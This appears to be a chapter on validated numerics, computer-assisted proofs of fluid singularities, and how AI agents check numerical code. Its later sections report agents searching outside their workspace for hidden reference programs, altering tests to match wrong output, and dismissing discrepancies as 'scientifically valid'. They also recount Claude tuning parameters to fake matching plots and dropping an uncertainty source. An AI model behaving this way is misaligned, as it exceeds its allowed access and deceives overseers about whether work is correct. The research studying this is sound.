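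The condition number κ depends on the problem, not the program. A good solver in double precision usually leaves a relative residual near 10⁻¹⁶, but if κ is 10¹², only about four digits of the answer are sure to be right. Without an estimate of κ, a small residual shows only that x̃ solves some nearby problem.

A computed answer to a differential equation may not be near any true solution. Breuer, Plum and McKenna computed an apparent lopsided solution of the Emden equation, although Gidas, Ni and Nirenberg had proved in 1979 that none exists. The false solution came from discretisation error.

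### Numbers with guaranteed bounds

*Interval arithmetic* replaces each number with a range that is guaranteed to contain it. The sum of [1,2] and [3,5] is [4,7]. When the computer rounds, it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the exact result always stays inside the range. *Validated numerics* uses such ranges to give results with proven bounds on every numerical error. The ranges already account for rounding error, but a theorem must bound the discretisation error, and the program then adds that bound to the range.

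In the 1980s Siegfried Rump built an example of what can happen without such bounds. It evaluates

333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b)

for a = 77617 and b = 33096. On the computer Rump used, single precision gave 1.172603, double precision gave 1.1726039400531 and extended precision gave 1.172603940053178. A tester who repeated the calculation with more digits would have been reassured. The true value is −0.827396…, so even the sign was wrong.

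Some terms in the formula are close to 8 × 10³⁶ and cancel almost completely. In exact arithmetic, everything before a/(2b) adds up to −2. Keeping track of a 2 beside numbers that large takes about 37 digits, and all three precisions had far fewer. Each run therefore lost the −2 and returned only a/(2b). The runs agreed because they all made the same error, as codes with a shared flaw do.

Interval arithmetic in double precision would have returned a range more than 10²¹ wide. That is useless as an answer, but it can't mislead anyone, and the user can increase the precision until the range is narrow. Ranges can also be wider than necessary. If x lies in [0,1], plain interval arithmetic gives [−1,1] for x − x, because it treats the two x's as unrelated. The guarantee covers only the formula as typed. If the rod program contains 3.14 in place of π, interval arithmetic will give a narrow, rigorous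 range around the wrong temperature.

The interval software may itself have bugs. One remedy is to run the arithmetic inside Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. George's *So, how fast is numerical computation in Lean?* describes FloatLib, a library with a command that proves inequalities by certified interval arithmetic. On one outside benchmark, this command alone proved 281 of 291 statements.

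### Proving that an exact solution is nearby

Validated numerics is most powerful when it turns an approximate solution into a proof that an exact one exists. The equation x² = 2 shows how. Suppose a program proposes 1.4142, and write the exact answer as 1.4142 + e. Since 2 − 1.4142² = 0.00003836, the unknown e must satisfy

e = (0.00003836 − e²)/2.8284

For any e between 0 and 0.00002, the right side lies between 0.0000135 and 0.0000136, which is inside the same range. A continuous function that maps a range into itself must leave some point in it unchanged, and that point is a solution. So there is an exact root within 0.00002 of 1.4142, and proving this does not require the value of √2.

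The residual is 0.00003836, dividing by 2.8284 corresponds to multiplying by A⁻¹, and e² is the nonlinear part of the equation. For a differential equation, the unknown e is a function, and the prover has to bound the residual everywhere, show that solving the linearised equation cannot enlarge the residual too much, and show that the nonlinear terms stay small. In 1988 Mitsuhiro Nakao published a method of this kind for elliptic equations, which include the equation for the rod's steady temperature.

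Warwick Tucker used interval arithmetic to settle a question about the Lorenz equations, three equations that model heated air in a very simplified way and are a standard example of chaos. Simulations since 1963 had shown paths that kept winding around a butterfly shape, but rounding errors grow so fast that nobody could be sure the exact equations behaved this way. Tucker's program covered part of a plane with small rectangles and computed ranges guaranteed to contain every path from each rectangle until it crossed the plane again. The paths always landed back inside the covered region, and nearby paths moved apart. Paths that pass close to the origin can stay there for any length of time, so Tucker analysed them separately. Because the same results apply to every later circuit, following each path for one circuit was enough to prove that the exact equations behave as the simulations had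 shown. Tucker announced the proof in 1999.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The same approach has recently answered the very old question of whether a smooth fluid flow can develop a *singularity*, a point where the speed, or the rate at which the fluid spins, becomes infinite in a finite time. An ordinary simulation cannot settle this, even if its numbers grow enormously, because a finite grid cannot distinguish infinite growth from growth that stops at a scale too small for the grid to resolve.

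The remedy is to look for solutions that keep their shape as they shrink. *Singularity Formation* (2026) writes them as

u(x,t) = (T − t)^(−α) U(x(T − t)^(−β))

where T is the time of the singularity and U is a fixed, finite profile. The equation u′ = u² shows why this helps. Its solutions become infinite, but putting in u = U/(T − t) gives U = U², so U = 1. The search for an infinity has become the search for an ordinary number, or in a fluid for an ordinary smooth function. A computer can find an approximate U and bound its residual. The prover must then show that the profile is stable enough for a real flow that starts near it to stay near it, after rescaling, until time T.

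*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) describes the history of one such case, the Euler equations for frictionless flow. Luo and Hou simulated a swirling flow inside a cylinder and found strong evidence of a singularity at the wall. Wang and colleagues then found the matching profile with a *physics-informed neural network*, which is trained until its residual is small at many sample points. Chen and Hou supplied the computer-assisted proof. Training the network could not have replaced this proof, because a small residual at the sample points does not limit the residual between them or the error in the profile.

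Networks can also find unstable profiles. A step-by-step simulation drifts away from these because the slightest deviation grows, but a network solves for the profile directly. By January 2026, networks had found many new candidates in simpler versions of the fluid problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (2026).

The proof does not depend on how the candidate was found. *Asymptotically Self-Similar Blowup for 3D Incompressible Euler* (2026), a computer-assisted proof for starting flows that are not perfectly smooth, comes with one folder of code that finds the candidate profile and another that proves the bounds. Readers can verify the proof without checking the first folder, because a coding mistake there could only have produced a poor candidate, which the code in the second folder would have rejected.

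Without the stability argument, a candidate is only evidence. *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, September 2026) used a network to find a profile for a fluid that fills all of space. A companion paper, *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026), reduces the missing proof to a large but finite list of estimates that a computer could verify.

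That month, about 100 AI agents at OpenAI reached the goal first, proving in some 50 hours that the Euler equations can develop a singularity with no outside force. The company reported this in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The paper's main result, also proved by the agents, is that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, a fluid at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it.

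OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* uses a residual in its proof, which is analytical and does not start from a numerical solution. The paper points out that any flow satisfies the equations if its residual is treated as the outside force. Testers use the same fact when they manufacture a solution. The hard part of the proof was finding a flow that becomes infinite while its residual stays smooth.

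OpenAI also published the proof in Lean. Hansen (2026) objects in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so checking it gives no assurance about the written proof. This is a fair warning to anyone who relies on the written argument. However, establishing the theorem requires only a valid Lean proof and a formal statement that expresses the intended claim, and people can read that statement without following the proof.

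On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, with heavy use of AI, released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity without any outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says that experts had expected its strategy. The proof builds an approximate solution numerically, in which the flow repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, and then uses rigorous perturbation theory to show that an exact solution lies nearby.

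The Lean proof has about 600,000 lines, but it assumes that a suitable numerical profile exists. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 21 November that neither the profile nor the interval-arithmetic check of it was public yet. The researchers had published only a hash, a short code that will let others confirm that the file released later is the same one. Without the file, outsiders can check that the singularity follows from the profile, but not that the profile exists.

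### Questions without such a check

Many scientific answers have no known certificate. A chemist looking for the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy can easily compute the energy of a proposed arrangement. Confirming that no other arrangement has a lower energy is harder, because there is no general equivalent of the multipliers that prove a solution to a linear program optimal. Samples from a posterior distribution also lack a certificate. Simulation-based calibration tests the sampler over many runs, but nobody can certify that a single list of draws came from the right distribution.

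Long chaotic simulations are the hardest case. In the Lorenz equations, nearby paths separate by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time. A range 10⁻¹⁶ wide grows to the size of the whole butterfly-shaped attractor after about 45 units, after which interval arithmetic can't give a useful position. Each extra digit extends the forecast by about 2.5 units, so a forecast for 1,000 units would need some 400 digits. That is practical for three equations but would be pointless for the weather, because nobody can measure the starting state to more than a few digits.

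Checking each time step separately can miss large errors, because every step may have a tiny residual while the computed path drifts far from the exact path with the same start. For some chaotic systems, mathematicians have proved that an exact path with a slightly different start stays close to the computed one for a long time. But this nearby path might be unusual, with averages unlike those of typical paths.

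Climate scientists mostly want such averages. Tucker's proof shows that a computer can establish facts about all the paths of a chaotic system at once, but the computation required grows steeply with the number of variables. Dividing the range of each variable into ten gives 1,000 boxes for three variables and a billion for nine, and a climate model has millions of variables. Nobody knows a rigorous way to check the average rainfall of a simulated century that takes less computation than running the simulation again.

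## How AI agents check the numerical code they write

AI agents now write many programs whose answers nobody can certify. An agent is a language model that can run code, read the results and revise its work. Agents usually test a program before handing it over, using the same kinds of checks as human testers. Several studies from 2026 measured how often agents accept wrong code by comparing the finished programs with reference implementations that the agents could not see.

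### Writing code and writing tests

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 AI models 17 tasks that use the finite element method, such as bending a thin plate, stretching a metal bar until it deforms permanently, and shaking a solid block. Each task described the physics, the numerical method, the inputs and the outputs in detail. Some tasks came in several versions that differed in how much code the researchers supplied. Each model attempted each task five times and could not run any code. A program counted as correct if its outputs matched those of a reference implementation on a set of hidden inputs.

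The models also wrote tests for the same functions, and the researchers told them what each test should examine. A test succeeded only if it accepted the reference implementation and rejected every faulty version the researchers had prepared for it. A test could fail by rejecting the correct code or by accepting a faulty version, and the score does not separate the two. The table shows seven of the models.

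| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.5% | 32.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the best model at writing programs, but it wrote successful tests only half the time. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third at writing tests, although nearly half its programs were wrong. The gap between programming and testing results is wider on individual tasks. One task asked for the Specht shape functions, formulas that describe how a triangular piece of a plate can bend. GPT-6 Astra got them wrong in all five attempts, but all its tests for them succeeded. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct plate program every time the researchers supplied some of the code, but none of its plate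 tests succeeded.

### Wrong programs that passed their own tests

Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run and revise their code in two set-ups, a minimal one of their own called SimpleAgent and a general-purpose one called OpenHands. In preliminary runs some agents searched outside their workspace for the reference programs, so the researchers isolated the agents. In 1,020 runs the agents submitted 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. The agents had checked all 249 in some way before submitting them.

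With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 had an estimated 96.5% chance of producing at least one correct program in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance that all three would be correct. Repeated attempts therefore do not remove the need for an oracle, because someone still has to pick the correct program when the three disagree.

Three AI models read the record of each failed run alongside the reference implementation and labelled the weaknesses in the agent's checking. A run could have several labels.

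| Weakness | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of test case | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for a vibrating solid only on a cube lined up with the axes. The program failed on a distorted grid. |
| Reliance on general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetric matrix and correct behaviour under rigid motion as proof that its program was right. It also failed on a distorted grid. |
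| Tests that share the code's error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading to work out the expected results. |
| Tests altered to fit | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| Code changed after testing | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote a formula after its tests had passed. The new version gave a negative total for permanent strain, which is impossible. |
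| Tolerance too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. |

A small example shows how a cube can hide a mistake. A finite element program computes slopes on a standard square with coordinates ξ and η, then converts them to the real shape of each element. Suppose an element is slanted, so that x = ξ + ½η and y = η. The slopes p in the x direction and q in the y direction must then satisfy

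p = ∂u/∂ξ and ½p + q = ∂u/∂η

For u = x, the right-hand sides are 1 and ½, which gives the correct slopes, p = 1 and q = 0. A programmer who swaps the rows and columns of the coefficients solves p + ½q = 1 and q = ½ instead, and gets p = 0.75 and q = 0.5. On a square element with sides along the axes, the swap changes nothing, so the faulty program still gives correct slopes.

Checking general properties does not expose this mistake either. The program multiplies the matrix of slopes by its own transpose, with the material's stiffness in between, so the result is symmetric even if the slopes are wrong. If the whole element shifts sideways, all the slopes in ξ and η are zero, and they stay zero under any conversion. These checks are weak evidence because a wrong program can pass them, just as a program with the wrong speed can still conserve mass. In 137 of the 249 cases (55%), the agent's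 tests had both weaknesses, a narrow set of cases and checks that were too general.

The percentages cover only failed submissions. Hamdi and colleagues did not label the 677 correct ones, and the agents that wrote those may have relied on general properties just as often. If so, the 70.3% would not explain why programs fail. The labels are also uncertain, because all three AI judges chose the same set of labels for only 104 of the runs, and a fourth model settled the other 145. Agreement among the judges ranged from 0.55 to 0.88 depending on the weakness, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

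A test that shares the code's error can pass even though the code is wrong, just as a test based on a manufactured solution can when that solution was derived from a misread equation. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* for nuclear engineering software, where similar models may now write both the program and its tests. Their rules for AI-written additions to TMAP8, a simulator of tritium in fusion reactors, require an independent human reviewer, whom an AI reviewer may help but not replace.

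It is easier to stop agents from submitting code they changed after testing. Fourteen of the 15 cases came from SimpleAgent, which accepted a submission if the agent's last run had ended without an error, without checking that the submitted code was the code the agent had run.

### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues next divided the work between two agents. The coder writes the program. The tester receives the task description and a compiled copy of the program, which it can run but not read, and writes tests from the description alone. It sends the coder its comments and the names of the failed tests. It reruns its tests on each new version, and only the tester can approve a submission.

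In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program to calculate how a rubber-like material stretches, and GPT-6 Astra tested it. Fable's first version reproduced a known exact solution, a uniform deformation, to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹. A human tester might well have stopped there. Astra tried other loads and grids, and seven of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one part of the calculation, which left four failures. Astra then moved every boundary point by the same amount. The interior points should have moved by that amount too, but one ended up in the wrong place.

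Fable traced this to a wrong derivative of a shape function. An element's shape functions add up to 1 everywhere, so their derivatives must add up to 0. A mistake in one derivative generally breaks this balance, and a uniform shift then produces a false strain. The third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had accumulated and matched the reference implementation. A check of a general property exposed the mistake, though GLM-5.2 had wrongly taken this kind of property as proof.

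When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, 79 of 85 programs were correct, and the estimated chance of three correct programs in three attempts was 88.8%, the highest in the study. When the roles were reversed, 75 of 85 were correct and the estimated chance was 84.7%.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the tester. Fable had already written 74 correct programs out of 85 in the first part of the study, when it could not run code, so it gained only one program from the whole arrangement. Astra improved more, from 70 to 79. But Hamdi and colleagues never ran either model as a single agent, so they cannot separate the effect of the tester from that of being able to run and revise code. The pairs also used stronger models than the single agents did. Claude Opus 5, working alone, submitted 164 programs in the two set-ups and got 12% of them wrong, compared with 7% and 12% for the two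 pairs. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and suggest repeating it with equal computing budgets.

The tester also approved all 16 of the wrong programs. Fifteen were for two tasks, the Specht shape functions and the version of the plate problem without supplied code. As tester, Astra accepted four wrong sets of Specht functions out of five, although every test it had written for them earlier had succeeded. In the earlier trial, the researchers had said what each test should examine and chosen the faults it had to find, whereas as tester Astra had to decide for itself what might be wrong.

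### Ready-made checks

An agent may accept a wrong program because it cannot build a good check, or because it does not know which check it needs. *Rules to Tools* (Ning, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the first explanation by asking agents to repair faulty programs from SciCode, a benchmark of research problems written by scientists. All the agents used the same version of DeepSeek Flash, had the same budgets and could run Python. They were given the same written rules, which set out the relation to check, the inputs to use and the tolerance. One group could also call a ready-made program that carried out the checks.

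One check tests whether a program correctly rotates functions on a sphere. A program that rotates them in the wrong direction still preserves their size and leaves them unchanged when the angle is zero, so testing those two properties would not reveal the error. The check therefore calculates the rotated function separately at four points on the sphere and compares the values with the program's.

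On 15 tasks, with two attempts each, agents given written rules repaired 26 of 30 programs and those given ready-made checks repaired 29. The agents with ready-made checks did better on three tasks, those with written rules did better on one, and the two groups tied on eleven. If the checks made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 62.5% of the time. On a separate set of 12 tasks, both groups repaired 13 of 24 programs. On five tasks that the researchers had used while developing the ready-made checks, agents with those checks repaired 7 of 10 programs and those with written rules repaired 3, although the agents started from different faulty programs.

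The ready-made checks reported a violation in only three of the 15 faulty programs that the agents started from. If the checks miss real faults in general as often, a program with a 20% chance of being wrong still has about a 17% chance after passing them.

For seven of the tasks, Ning and colleagues confirmed that the checks accepted correct programs, and the checks detected all seven faults they seeded. But they had aimed each seeded fault at one particular check. The checks caught only one of the seven programs whose errors had not been seeded. Detecting seeded faults that resemble the checks is therefore little evidence that the checks will catch mistakes nobody anticipated.

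Agents given ready-made checks did better on three tasks, but in two of these the starting program already passed the checks. In one of the two, a molecular simulation, the successful agents used ordinary Python to correct the pressure and the treatment of molecules that cross the edge of the box. The supplied checks had flagged neither problem. Each group made only two attempts per task, so chance could explain the difference between them.

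On the 15 tasks, agents that could call the checks used 87% more processor time than those that could not. In a separate trial on 12 differential equations, both groups repaired nearly every program, but the agents with the checks wrote 31% less text to do so. Ning and colleagues did not record how long the checks took to write.

### Code that ran and measured the wrong thing

A program can run smoothly and pass every automatic check but still contain mistakes in its physics. *LQCDMASTER* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for lattice quantum chromodynamics, which calculates the properties of protons and similar particles by placing quarks on a grid of points in space and time. One wrong index or sign in a lattice program can give a plausible value for the wrong quantity.

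The agent, which used GPT-5.4, inspected its code without running it, had a language model criticise it, and then ran it as a test. These steps caught routine mistakes, such as mismatched indices, arrays of the wrong shape and a runtime failure. A separate program without any AI wrote the longest formulas, because the number of terms grows very fast. The formula for a triton, a nucleus of three particles, has 2,880 terms.

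On 70 tasks, all the finished programs ran. Gao and colleagues compared each one with an expert-written program for the same task, and 63 agreed to about 12 decimal places. Three others differed only by an overall sign, which depends on a convention. The remaining four, which dealt with how protons and related particles respond to a current, were wrong. All four had passed the static checks and the test run, and only the comparison with the experts' programs revealed the errors.

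When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 56 programs matched and 11 failed, mostly in different kinds of task from those where GPT-5.4 had failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often assigned the wrong types of quark to mesons, which GPT-5.4 had handled without an error. A list of one model's weak points may therefore be a poor guide to where the next model needs checking.

The agent took 3.5 to 11 minutes to write a program of this kind, compared with one to eight hours for experts. Most of the time saved is lost if an expert has to write a second program to check the first. Gao and colleagues wrote an independent program for one calculation that nobody had done before, and the results of the two programs agreed within their statistical uncertainty. They mention no such comparison for the masses they computed for the triton and other nuclei.

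### What eight projects relied on

Outside benchmarks, nobody supplies hidden reference answers, so people who use agents have to find their own standard for judging the code. The OpenAI field report by Li and colleagues describes how eight projects, including bayesm-rs, did so.

| Project | What the agents did | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| cyvcf2, which reads files of genetic variants | Replaced the build system | The existing tests, written by people |
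| HI.SIM, which simulates DNA reads | Made it faster | Output identical to the last byte |
| hifiasm, which assembles genomes | Made it faster | The same ordering of DNA reads as before, on data kept aside |
| MHCflurry, which predicts targets for immune cells | Moved it to a newer machine-learning library | The old model's predictions, within a small tolerance |
| rustar-aligner, which locates RNA reads in a genome | Rewrote an abandoned program, STAR | Agreement with STAR, read by read |
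| RustQC, which checks the quality of RNA data | Merged 15 tools into one | The same numbers as the 15 tools |
| bayesm-rs, for Bayesian statistics | Rewrote and extended it | Close averages, then calibration |
| HelixForge, which inserts mutations into real DNA data | Rebuilt it for graphics processors | Recovery of the mutations requested |

The sample is not representative. Li and colleagues collected accounts of work that contributors had finished, so failed projects are probably missing. They did not reproduce every result, and they relied mostly on contributors' own judgement of how much effort the agents had saved. The accounts are more useful for their details of what went wrong.

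Several contributors describe the weaknesses that Hamdi and colleagues labelled. Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, reports that the agents nearly always noticed small numerical differences from the original tools, but then declared them "scientifically valid" to finish the job. James Ferguson, who built a data-compression library called svb, found that the agent repeatedly wrote simplified methods that were wrong, along with tests that passed without showing that the methods were correct. He caught these by reading the code.

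An agent may also trust a test too readily. In HelixForge, a check on the balance between the two strands of DNA gave a false alarm because of how it sampled the data. The agents then changed the main program, which was not at fault.

Comparisons with a trusted program also missed errors. In one test, rustar-aligner matched STAR on position and four other fields for more than 99.8% of 10,000 reads. The contributors had not compared quality scores. When they ran rustar-aligner inside a complete analysis pipeline, they found that it added 33 to every score. Other discrepancies had distorted later estimates of gene activity.

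An overall score can also lead an agent to reject a correct repair. When rustar-aligner agreed with STAR on about 90% of reads, several bugs overlapped, so fixing one lowered the agreement, and the agent undid the fix. The contributors solved this by letting the agent add printed output to both programs and trace single reads until the programs diverged. They also had to tell it to accept a lower score temporarily.

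In seven of the eight projects, people decided whether the work was correct. The exception was HI.SIM, where the agent built its own benchmark and checks with essentially no help after the first instruction. The output had to be byte-identical, so the agent had no tolerance to loosen and no expected value to misread. Few numerical programs can use that standard, because harmless changes alter the last digits and a new simulation has no earlier output to match.

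## Whether such checks can vouch for AI answers that no evaluator can compute

Researchers can count an AI agent's wrong programs only if they have a correct one to compare them with. They have nothing to compare when a system answers a question that is beyond them, such as a formula nobody has derived or a forecast for 2040. They can still apply partial oracles. The argument for trusting an answer because it passes them needs four premises:

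1. The evaluator knows some properties that the right answer must have.
2. The system's wrong answers usually lack at least one of these properties.
3. Nobody chose or adjusted the answer to make it pass.
4. The checker does not make the same mistakes as the system.

Rejecting an answer requires only the first premise, because an answer that lacks a necessary property is wrong. The other three premises concern f, the share of wrong answers that a check accepts. Passing the check is good evidence that an answer is correct if f is small for the system's ordinary mistakes and neither tuning nor a shared mistake has raised it.

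### Known properties of an unknown answer

A favourable case comes from particle physics. Gluons are particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists calculate the probabilities of their collisions from numbers called *scattering amplitudes*. Each gluon spins in one of two directions, called plus and minus. Physicists had often assumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if only one gluon is minus. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) showed that it can be nonzero for certain momenta, which cannot occur in ordinary spacetime.

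They worked out the amplitudes for three to six gluons. The general expression for six has 32 terms, but in one region of the momenta the results shrink to short products:

A₃ = ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃)

A₄ = ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃) × ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁)

Each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the gluons in its subscript. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured that the pattern continues for any number of gluons, with one more bracket for each additional gluon. Another OpenAI model, not yet public, then proved the conjecture.

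The researchers checked the formula by hand against the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds the amplitude for many gluons from results for fewer and is equivalent to adding up every possible process. They also checked it against Steven Weinberg's theorem about what happens as one gluon's energy goes to zero. In the four-gluon case, A₄ must then become A₃ × ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁), and the formula above has that form. Other checks used symmetries, such as the rule that cyclically renumbering the gluons doesn't change the amplitude.

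These checks differ greatly in strength. Weinberg's theorem and the symmetries only relate amplitudes to one another, so they would still hold if every amplitude were zero, as physicists had presumed, or twice its true size. The recursion excludes both errors because it starts from a definite value and produces a number for each amplitude. The cooling rod tests had the same weakness as the theorem and the symmetries, since relations between runs could not detect a wrong diffusivity without one known answer.

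Before the proof, the formula matched known results for three to six gluons, and the recursion could test it for seven or eight. The proof made the other checks unnecessary, as a certificate would. Physicists have extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) gives a five-particle case in which the general expression expands into 44 terms. In a special region, the whole amplitude reduces to a product of three brackets, as the general formula predicts.

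A government might ask an AI system which energy policy will leave the country best off in fifty years. The evaluator has no recursion for deriving the fifty-year answer from the five-year one, and no theorem that gives the answer in a limiting case. The evaluator can check for little more than coherence, which means that the advice should not change with the wording of the question and the recommendations should not contradict one another.

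Economists have proved that a person's purchases at various prices satisfy a certain axiom if and only if some consistent set of preferences would explain them. Similar theorems cover probabilities and choices under risk. Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality* that an evaluator who checks these axioms has therefore tested everything this standard of rationality implies about the answers. But passing these checks shows only that some beliefs and goals would explain the answers. Andrews stresses that these could be terrible, so an adviser who consistently preferred to make the country poorer could pass.

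Coherence can also be easy to achieve. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5, now a very old model, averaged more than 0.997 out of 1 on a purchasing test of this kind, higher than human subjects. The test was simple, with only two goods to choose between.

Some parts of policy advice have more structure to test. Costs must add up, emissions must match the fuel burned, and probabilities must obey the rules of probability. Testing those parts is worthwhile, but passing the tests supports only the parts tested, not the fifty-year comparison.

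### Do wrong answers break the rules?

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed using such rules to test AI systems that outperform people. Their method is a form of metamorphic testing, with questions as the inputs. If the answers break a rule, at least one of them must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

The first tests used chess, where programs have long been better than any person. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Nobody can say whether a rating of 0.3 is right, but even a beginner knows that the rating should not change when the board is rotated, if there are no pawns and castling is impossible. The table shows how often Leela's ratings changed when they should have stayed almost the same.

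| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but in one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven. A genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered positions to make the violations worse found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling.

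The good result in the last row of the table may not be evidence that Leela's judgement is sound. Programs of its type generally show their neural network the board from the point of view of the player to move, so swapping the sides gives the network nearly the same input. If Leela does this, it would pass the test however bad its judgement was.

Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on legal decisions. They asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one. They also tested a different model that predicted whether a court case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

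Their third subject was forecasting. GPT-4 had to give probabilities for an event and its opposite, for reworded versions of a question, and for pairs of events linked by Bayes' rule. It also had to predict quantities that move in only one direction, such as world records. Its answers violated the expected relationship by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 11% of the tests on opposites, 12.5% on rewordings, 16% on one-way quantities and 59% on Bayes' rule.

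These results are counts of violations, so they show that some errors break the rules but not how many break none. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that passing simple checks would not make a better model trustworthy. Estimating f requires cases where the correct answer eventually becomes known, as in forecasting.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared forecasters' results on ten consistency checks with their accuracy. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts, and inaccuracy by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). For questions taken from forecasting websites, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across forecasters was 0.92 for a check that P(A) × P(B given A) equals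 P(A and B), and 0.60 for a check that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. For questions written from news articles, the correlation was 0.71 for the check on conditional probabilities and −0.36 for the check on opposites, which means that forecasters who were more consistent on opposites tended to be less accurate.

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question shows why the checks differ so much. These answers satisfy seven of the ten rules, including the one on opposites, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%. They violate the conditional rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

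Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, on the next day's returns of various stocks. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall in one range, 0.3833 for the adjoining range, and 0.8167 for the two together. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833, so a gambler who buys the separate bets and sells the combined one profits whatever happens. The guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 across models. The Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.91.

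This is good evidence for preferring one forecaster to another, but much weaker evidence that a particular forecast is accurate, because a stronger model tends to be both more consistent and more accurate without either causing the other. Some of the models may also have seen the stock returns in training, which would have affected their accuracy scores. Andrews and Sarkar give an extreme example of a coherent but inaccurate forecaster, one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

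False alarms are a problem too, because a rule about ordinary language may not hold exactly. Terragni describes about 560,000 metamorphic tests of three language models, which failed 18% of them on average. Researchers examined 937 of the violations by hand and found that about 62% were real mistakes. In others, a paraphrase had changed the meaning or two different outputs were both acceptable. An evaluator who cannot judge the answers must still be able to judge whether the questions are related as the rule requires.

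### Answers made to pass

A check loses value when a system can keep trying until something passes. With a 20% chance of error and a check that accepts one wrong answer in twenty, as before, a pass lowers the chance of error to about 1%. But if the system tries up to 50 unrelated wrong answers when it cannot find the right one, at least one will pass 92% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of error only to about 19%.

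In practice the attempts are not random, and a capable system may need far fewer than 50. Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, saw this while supervising Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation, which he describes in *Vibe physics* (2026). The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles after an electron and a positron collide. The C-parameter's distribution has a kink, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximations break down. Schwartz gave Claude only written instructions and never edited a file.

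After three days Claude had written a 20-page draft, and its theoretical curves matched a simulation. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he learned that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. Later Schwartz asked for a plot with a standard uncertainty band. Claude decided that one source of uncertainty made the band too wide, left it out, and smoothed the curve. The final, correct plot looks similar to the faked one, so a reader could not have told them apart by eye.

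The most serious error was in the factorisation formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Everything else in the paper depended on this formula. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed the error at first because the formula looked natural, and then took hours to confirm that it was wrong.

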